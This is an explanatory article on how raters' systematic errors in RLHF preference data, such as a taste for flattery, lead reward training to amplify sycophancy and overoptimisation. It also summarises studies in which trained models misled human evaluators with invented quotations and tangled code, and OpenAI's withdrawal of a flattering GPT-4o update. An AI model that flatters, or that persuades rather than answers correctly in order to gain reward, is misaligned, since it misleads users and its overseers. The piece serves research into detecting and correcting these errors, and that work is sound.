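# Modelling a supervisor's systematic mistakes in AI training

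## Random noise and systematic error in raters' labels

Developers train AI chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question and the developer uses many such choices to adjust the model. Anyone who makes these judgements is called a *rater*, including an AI that stands in for a person. Some of a rater's mistakes are random, and are as likely to favour one answer as the other. Others are systematic. For example, a rater may prefer answers that flatter, sound confident or run long, and may miss faults that only an expert would notice. Modelling a supervisor's systematic mistakes means describing these errors precisely enough that a developer can measure them and remove them from the training signal. Random mistakes need far less attention because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

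### From comparisons to a trained model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. First, the developer takes a language model that has already learned to continue text and fine-tunes it on curated pairs of prompts and good responses. Raters then compare the model's outputs two at a time, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like the response. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned version. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt.

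Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r(x,A)$ on prompt $x$, and B has score $r(x,B)$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A's score minus B's score equals the log-odds that a rater chooses A, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. When the scores are equal, raters choose each response half the time. When they differ by 1, raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

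The developer fits the reward model by looking for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes $-\log \sigma(\hat r_{\text{chosen}} - \hat r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's current score, and adjusts the network to reduce this quantity. The calculation uses only the choices, so if raters prefer A to B 40% of the time, the best-fitting value for A's score minus B's is $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.4, whatever the raters' reasons were.

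Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the last stage as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the one it had before this stage. $\beta$ sets the *optimisation pressure*. When it is large, the penalty has little weight and training strongly favours high scores.

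Training maximises the *proxy score*. The developer wants *true quality*, which is how good an output is by the standard the developer intends, whether or not a rater can see it. True quality appears in neither formula and can influence the policy only through the raters' choices, so the kinds of mistakes raters make matter a good deal.

### Flattery in an invented example

Suppose a user writes that two successive pay rises of 10% come to 20%, when they come to 21%. One reply contains the correct figure, and the other contains a compliment on the user's arithmetic followed by the wrong figure. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

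In a simple example, a correct reply is better than a wrong one by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, and raters comparing two plain replies judge on that difference alone. Flattery adds 1.4 to the rater's score for a reply, which makes it a *cue*, a feature of a response that changes its rating without changing its true quality. If only the wrong reply flatters, the correct reply's advantage becomes 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the rater scores the wrong reply 0.4 higher. A reward model that fits these choices well also scores the wrong reply higher, and a policy trained on that score drifts towards *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users or endorse their beliefs at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

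The table gives the share of judgements that favour the better reply. The third column shows this share for majority votes among nine independent raters. The last column shows what the share would be for single raters if 30% of their labels were reversed at random.

| Pair of replies | One rater | Majority of nine | One rater, 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flatters | 73% | 93% | 59% |
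| The better one flatters | 92% | over 99% | 67% |
| The worse one flatters | 40% | 27% | 46% |

In the first row, the raters' errors are *random label noise*: they favour no particular kind of response, and they shrink when a developer averages many labels. The third row shows *systematic error*, which goes in the same direction whenever a certain feature or situation is present, so averaging doesn't remove it. A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater when each rater is right more than half the time, as at 73%, but less accurate when each is right less than half the time, as at 40%. With 99 raters on the pay-rise question, the majority would choose the correct reply only about 2% of the time.

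If labels are flipped at rate $\varepsilon$, a preference of $p$ becomes $\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$, so at a 30% flip rate every preference keeps two-fifths of its distance from 50%. The preference of 73% falls to 59%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.0 to about 0.37, but the order of the two replies stays right. More labels can make up for the flips. A majority of nine raters who are each right 59% of the time is right 72% of the time, and a majority of 99 is right about 97% of the time. For the flattered pairs, flips move the preference from 40% to 46%, and the wrong reply stays ahead.

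Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated the benign case, in which raters' errors average zero. They generated 10,000 exam responses with known true scores and 200 raters, then evaluated an automated scorer against the average of more and more raters. As raters were added, the scorer's measured performance approached its performance against the true scores, even for the group of raters who agreed with each other least. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that errors average zero.

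Systematic error can persist even when it affects only some labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who consider raters working under stress, multiply the fraction of judgements made in a shifted state by the size of the shift. If 20% of judgements lean by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by 3 points, and collecting more labels does not correct it. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 in the reward model's scores. That gap is tiny for one pair but matters more when the same lean recurs over a whole class of prompts. They offer stress as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it in a working pipeline, but the arithmetic holds for any cause.

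Bias is different from correlation, though people easily confuse the two. Raters who share an employer, a region and regular exposure to unpleasant material may make correlated errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation makes any average less precise, but a bias can survive averaging without it. Nine raters who have never met but all like compliments will still produce the 27% in the table.

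Whether an error averages out also depends on what the developer averages over. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a labelling error into parts that come from the item, the person and the circumstances of the moment, such as tiredness. A rater who dislikes bullet points errs consistently, but in a large and varied panel other raters' quirks may offset that error. If an item misleads nearly everybody, averaging over more raters doesn't remove the error. Flattery in the example is an error of this kind, because different raters make the same mistake about the same response.

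A single figure for label accuracy doesn't distinguish random from systematic error. If flattery appears in the better reply as often as in the worse one, the raters in the example are right 66% of the time overall, the average of 92% and 40%. Unbiased raters with 16% of their labels flipped at random would also be right 66% of the time, but collecting more labels would be enough to overcome those random errors. Published estimates of noise leave the same ambiguity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimate that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, are noisy, but not how many of those errors are systematic.

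Some consistent errors are harmless, however. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so a rater who is equally generous to every response changes nothing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a result consistent with this for reward models trained from graded ratings. Systematic shifts in the rating scale left average accuracy on a standard test between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 with no added noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports damage from a similar-looking error, but its models had to predict the ratings themselves, so an offset could not cancel out. When half the simulated annotators scored everything up to two points too high or too low, the models explained less than 40% of the variation in ratings. They still explained more than 50% when 30% of the data had random noise of up to three points,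 though the comparison is loose because the contamination levels differ. For training on comparisons, the errors to worry about are those that affect only one response in a pair.

### The objection from label noise

Neural networks can learn to recognise images accurately even when random labels far outnumber correct ones, a well-known result that seems to make raters' errors unimportant. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added a fixed number of randomly labelled examples to standard image collections for every correctly labelled one. With 100 random labels per correct one, a network still recognised handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, networks reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On the much larger ImageNet, they reached 70% with five, counting an answer as right if it was among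 the network's five best guesses.

They explain this as a form of averaging. Training moves a network in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. Steps from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. However, the number of clean labels needed rises with the amount of noise.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested patterned noise, which is closer to human error. They gave a digit-recognising network 20 noisy labels for each clean one and made the wrong labels favour particular digits, such as those a network most often confuses with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved a related limit for noise that makes all wrong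 labels equally likely. With $K$ classes and enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of noise is below $(K-1)/K$, which is one half for a choice between two options.

Reward models behave much the same way. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed preference labels at random and found little effect on performance until they had reversed 30 to 40% of them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, did the same on HH-RLHF with two networks, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller network's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller network and about 33% for the larger. As expected from the arithmetic above, random flips weaken a preference long before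 they reverse it. The objection is that if networks can tolerate this many wrong labels, biased raters should make a trained assistant only a little worse.

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) widely known as the "List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns the errors too, because the best prediction of what raters will choose includes their mistakes. Yudkowsky also holds that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

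The first half of this reply is right, and the label-noise experiments support it. In the digit experiment, networks coped with patterned noise as long as the correct label remained the most likely one. On the pay-rise question, the correct response gets only 40% of the votes, so that condition fails and collecting more data makes the network more confident in the wrong ranking. Rolnick and colleagues also did not test this kind of pattern. In their experiments, the wrong label could depend on the picture's true class but not on anything else in the picture, whereas here the error depends on a cue in the content of a particular response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this dependence by letting the chance of a reversed label vary with features of the responses, such as length.

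Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the widest score gaps, or on the pairs with the narrowest. Wu then measured how often each trained network ranked new pairs differently from a network trained on the original labels. The smaller network's rankings differed on 20% of pairs after random swaps, 23% after swaps on the widest-gap pairs, and 40% after swaps on the narrowest-gap pairs. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, gives 44%. All three 30% conditions had the same number of wrong labels, so the differences between them came from which pairs were mislabelled.

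These swaps were artificial and did not depend on any cue, but a cue does its harm in close pairs. Flattery that adds 1.4 to a reply's apparent quality reverses the order of two replies only if their true qualities differ by less than 1.4. A reply that is better by 2.0 would still lead a flattering rival by 0.6 and win 65% of the time.

The second half of Yudkowsky's reply describes a limit, perfect learning followed by perfect maximisation, and a pattern in raters' errors is not enough to support it. Actual training has finite data, an imperfect reward model and a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. The pattern means that more labels will not remove the errors, but it doesn't show how large they are in real preference data, which responses they favour, how much of the pattern a reward model picks up, or how far training at ordinary values of $\beta$ moves a policy towards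 the mistakes. These have to be measured, and the answers could differ from one cue to the next. Regularity can also help, which Yudkowsky does not dwell on. If an error is predictable and has a short description, a developer can in principle write it down and correct for it, which nobody can do with a random slip.

### Error and disagreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this a research problem in its Alignment Project. Under the heading "systematic human error", AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists causes that include idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In AISI's set-up, a model produces text, code or actions, and the developer trains it on the preferences that one or more people express about these outputs. These raters may also state how confident they are, and other AI systems may help them. The model has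 more information about the task than the raters or any AI system that helps them. AISI asks how the developer can still end up with a model whose outputs are good, when the raters' approval is all there is to train on. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people with limited information still produce a good collective result.

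Much of this argument depends on AISI's assumption that outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it at the time of rating. For example, code that looks fine may fail when somebody runs it, and an investment plan may turn out well or badly. Without such a fact, it would be meaningless to say that raters are wrong about the flattered pair 60% of the time, and the 40% would only measure how popular the reply described as correct is. The assumption is safe for the pay rises, which come to 21% whatever anyone thinks.

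In some tasks, raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. One user wants only the figure, another wants the working, and a rater who prefers the longer reply has made no mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which remarks they label as toxic. Such differences are as regular as a taste for flattery, and averaging doesn't remove them either. A label is therefore an error only if it departs from the standard the developer intends, however regular the pattern behind it. A developer who wanted a cheerful companion might count compliments as part of a reply's quality, and for that product they would no longer be a misleading cue.

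Chew and colleagues build the distinction into a statistical model with two versions. In the first, each item has a single true label, and every departure from it is an error. In the second, each annotator has their own true label for the item, and an error is a departure from that label, as when a tired person clicks the wrong button. They also give a way to check which version better describes a set of labels, and they try it on a task where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the first version fits better, a bias that annotators share is a fault for the developer to correct. If the second fits better, pooling everyone's choices into one score overrides the minority's preferences, as would a bias correction that treated the minority's labels as mistakes.

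## How training against a biased score makes answers worse

On the pay-rise question, the flattering reply's lead of 0.4 reflects a 60–40 split among raters. A policy trained on that score can end up giving the flattering reply nearly always, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. This is because the policy's behaviour depends not only on the gap between the scores, but also on how often it flattered before training and on the optimisation pressure β.

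### How a small lead becomes a habit

The trade-off between a high score and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has an exact solution. Shapira and colleagues use it as an idealised picture of training:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta \hat r}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores 0.4 more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{0.4\beta}$, which is about 1.5 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 5 and 55 at β = 10.

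Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that before training 30% of the policy's replies agree with a user's false belief and 70% correct it. Correct replies score 0 and agreeing ones score 0.4. At β = 1, the agreeing replies have a weight of 0.3 × 1.49 = 0.45, against 0.7 for the correct ones, so their share rises to 0.45/1.15, or 39%.

| Optimisation pressure β | Agreeing replies | Correct replies | Mean proxy score |
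|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 76% | 24% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.38 |

A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it improve steadily from 0.12 to 0.38. Meanwhile, the share of correct replies falls from 70% to 4%. Because the true quality of a correct reply is 1.0 higher than that of an incorrect one, average true quality drops by 0.66.

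The policy doesn't need to understand flattery for this to happen. Some of its replies already contain a compliment, those replies score a little higher, and training makes them more common. The same happens with invented statistics, shows of certainty and any other rhetorical device that raises a reply's rating without improving the answer.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy gives little protection here, because a policy can make an already common behaviour universal without moving far. At β = 10, the policy has moved about 1.0 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that always agreed would have moved only $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats.

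### Which behaviours grow

The same formula gives the direction of change for any behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ measure some feature of a response, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\beta \hat r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

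To prove this, we start with the average of $g$ after training, which is the starting policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta\hat r}$ divided by $Z$, the starting policy's average of $e^{\beta\hat r}$. Subtracting the starting policy's average of $g$ gives the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta\hat r}$ divided by $Z$, because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when, among the starting policy's responses, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta\hat r}$.

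For a yes-or-no feature, the change equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing replies, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting replies. In the example at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.49 / 1.15 = 0.09, the rise from 30% to 39%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a policy that almost never goes along with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge effectively escapes amplification, but this is true only under weak pressure. If 1% of replies agree with a false belief at the start and they have the same lead of 0.4, their share rises to only 1.5% at β = 1 but to 36% at β = 10.

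When β is small, $e^{\beta\hat r}$ is close to $1+\beta\hat r$, so whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy. At β = 1, this approximation predicts a rise of 8.4 points, close to the actual rise of nine. At β = 10, it correctly predicts a rise, but the predicted 84 points is impossible from a start of 30%.

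Under stronger pressure, average scores can predict even the direction of change wrongly, because $e^{\beta\hat r}$ grows so fast that a few very high scores can dominate the average weight. Suppose every correct reply scores 1 and 99% of agreeing replies score 0, but the remaining 1% contain unusually effective flattery and score 3. Correct replies score much higher on average, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At β = 5, however, agreement is 99%, and nearly all of it comes from the replies with effective flattery. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which average scores favour agreement but rare correct replies eventually dominate.

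### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The mean reward gap belongs to the reward model, but it comes from the raters. The comparisons that matter are between one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, which Shapira and colleagues call *mixed pairs*. Their measure of raters' bias on a prompt is the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply in such a pair:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right],$$

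where $y_1$ is an agreeing reply and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting policy. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the developer has unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. In the running example every mixed pair splits 60–40, so both are 0.4.

Real choices fit the Bradley–Terry model only roughly. In that case the gap is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $B$ = 0.4 and probabilities between 20% and 80%, an average error below 6.4 percentage points guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. If the probabilities range from 5% to 95%, the error must be below 1.9 points for the same guarantee. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four responses in which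 $B$ is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07, so a positive $B$ does not guarantee a positive gap when the model fits badly.

Counting how often raters choose the agreeing reply is simpler than averaging log-odds, but Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward may not favour agreeing replies even if raters choose them most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are smooth and beat a correct reply 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing reply 54% of the time. But on the log-odds scale the smooth replies score 0.41 and the fawning ones −4.6, so agreeing replies average −0.09, which is below the 0 for correct replies.

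This should not reassure a developer much, because the warning concerns the average reward, and training changes the mix of replies behind that average. It removes the fawning replies and makes the smooth ones more common, so the scores of the best agreeing replies matter more here than the average over all of them. In this example, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. It rises from 30% at the start to 37% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 5.

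Raters who favour whatever the user believes will produce a positive $B$ on prompts from both sides of a dispute, so a developer cannot remove the bias by balancing the opinions in the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person may hold the misconception that a good reply would correct.

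### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without further training through *best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. N sets the optimisation pressure. If $U$ is the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With N = 8, the top-scoring response becomes eight times as likely and the median response a sixteenth as likely. The change in the average of any behaviour measure $g$ is again a covariance, $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$.

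Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so a small lead can do as much damage as a large one. In the running example, it returns a correct reply only if all N draws are correct, which happens with probability $0.7^N$. It therefore returns an agreeing reply 76% of the time with four draws and 94% with eight. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.4, as long as every agreeing reply still scored above every correct one. When the two kinds' scores overlap, as they usually will, a smaller lead does less damage.

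Shapira and colleagues tested their theory with best-of-N. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public collection, in versions where the user puts pressure on the model, either by suggesting an answer while admitting to being unsure or by challenging the model's first answer and asking whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

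The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all the reward models, so using a larger one did not help within this range of sizes. On most prompts the correcting replies scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that optimisation makes a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

To check the prediction, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average and fell on prompts where correcting replies did. Across all prompts, the policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

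The agreement with theory is less impressive because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies, and selecting by a score tends to favour whatever scores higher. The test does show that a gap measured on replies one model wrote to instructions predicts which of another model's ordinary replies the reward model will pick.

Some of the gap behind the estimate of 30–40% may reflect style. A reply written under an instruction to support the user may be warmer or more assertive as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. We also cannot tell from the scores whether the raters preferred agreement or the reward model generalised badly from sound choices. Shapira and colleagues leave out the second possibility in their theory by assuming unlimited data, and they have not yet tested the penalty on agreement that they derive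 from that theory.

### Estimation error and shared bias

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score, but past a certain point it fell while the proxy score kept rising.

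For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given $d$ and had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

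Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. A policy that seeks high scores then finds some responses that are good and some that are merely lucky. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero, a response with proxy score $s$ has an expected true quality of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

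If quality and the score's error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so the score is too high, but expected quality still rises with it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in quality to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after added length stops improving them.

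More data reduces errors of this kind, though slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, raising it further brings no more gain and risks lowering true reward. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3 nats.

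They tested how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. When they drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, about a third of them differed from the noiseless labels, but the growth curve had much the same shape, as one would expect with random label noise.

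Neither experiment could detect a bias shared by the raters, because both treated the gold model's scores as true quality. If the gold model gave extra credit for flattery, a more flattering answer counted as a better one. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, noting that a mismatch between labels and what people actually want is a further source of over-optimisation that their set-up does not capture.

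Neither stopping early nor collecting more comparisons helps on the pay-rise question. In Gao and colleagues' curves, moderate optimisation improves the gold score, so the developer tries to stop near the peak. In the running example, the share of correct replies falls from the start, so any training against this score makes the policy worse at this question.

Averaging over many prompts can hide the difference. Suppose flattery decides the outcome on 20% of prompts, as in the running example. On the other 80%, no reply flatters and the correct reply scores 1.0 higher. The policy starts at 70% correct on both kinds of prompt.

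| β | Correct, prompts with flattery | Correct, other prompts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 61% | 86% | 81% |
| 3 | 41% | 98% | 87% |
| 5 | 24% | over 99% | 85% |
| 10 | 4% | over 99% | 81% |

The last column rises and then falls, much like the curves of Gao and colleagues, even though this reward model has no estimation error. A developer cannot tell from the shape of such a curve whether to collect more labels or correct the existing ones. The overall figure is also well above its starting point at every β in the table, so a developer who saw only a single accuracy score might think training had worked.

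Training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that results from these methods fit the same kind of curve as results from reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Adding a correction for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

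### Do the trained models mislead people?

In all these experiments, software judged the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a coding benchmark. The trained models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, which are small and dated by 2026 standards.

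For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about such questions. They trained another against a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

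Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them. Nobody saw the same question twice. The right answers were known independently of their judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
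|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although these were correct hardly more often. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. They were still trying, since the readers used their full three minutes with both the original and trained models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

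Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but after training they were consistent and backed by selective or invented quotations. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused these changes.

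Wen and colleagues describe this as a standard RLHF pipeline, but their published code shows some unusual choices. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The policy received only the opening of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a policy can raise its score by arguing well but not by reading well. The programming set-up also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

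The researchers who found these problems re-ran the simulated part of the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the proxy score, to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the original pattern was fragile even with shortened passages. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they did not re-train models for the other reading set-up or for programming.

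Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that shortened inputs are common in training software. That fairly describes some supervision, but only supervision at its weakest. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. They are still good evidence that when a judge cannot check the facts, training can raise the score through persuasion alone, and that the resulting arguments also work on people who are short of time. The re-run suggests that such cases could be remedied by giving the reward model the evidence it needs to check an answer.

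In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an explanation from that year in which OpenAI attributed such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. This fits the amplification account, but a company's diagnosis of its own failure is not a controlled experiment, and it does not separate how biased the feedback was from how strongly OpenAI optimized the model for it.

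## Finding where raters' judgements depart from the truth

The most direct way to find raters' systematic errors is to give raters questions whose answers the developer already knows. Where such questions are scarce, the developer can add a single cue to a response and see whether raters' choices change, or search existing labels for features that correlate with raters' choices. Only some of these methods compare raters with the truth, while others compare a reward model with its raters, and readers can easily mistake which comparison a published result makes.

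### Items with known answers

*Calibration items* are rating tasks whose right answer the developer knows independently, perhaps because the answer is a sum or because a program failed when run. The developer mixes them into the ordinary tasks so that raters cannot tell them apart, then counts how often raters choose the worse response. With 100 independent judgements, the developer can estimate an error rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points, and with 400, to within about five.

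An overall error rate doesn't show whether a particular cue, such as flattery, is causing raters' mistakes. To find out, the developer needs to compare items where the worse response has the cue, items where the better one does, and items where neither does. If raters favour flattery, they will make more errors when the worse response flatters than when neither does, and fewer when the better one flatters. If they are only careless, their error rate will be similar across all three groups.

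Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, built a test from 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that organic farming does not use pesticides. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access compared two replies to a user who had stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, rated as more likely to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also did worse on harder misconceptions, and in the hardest group it scored the agreeing reply above the correction 45% of the time.

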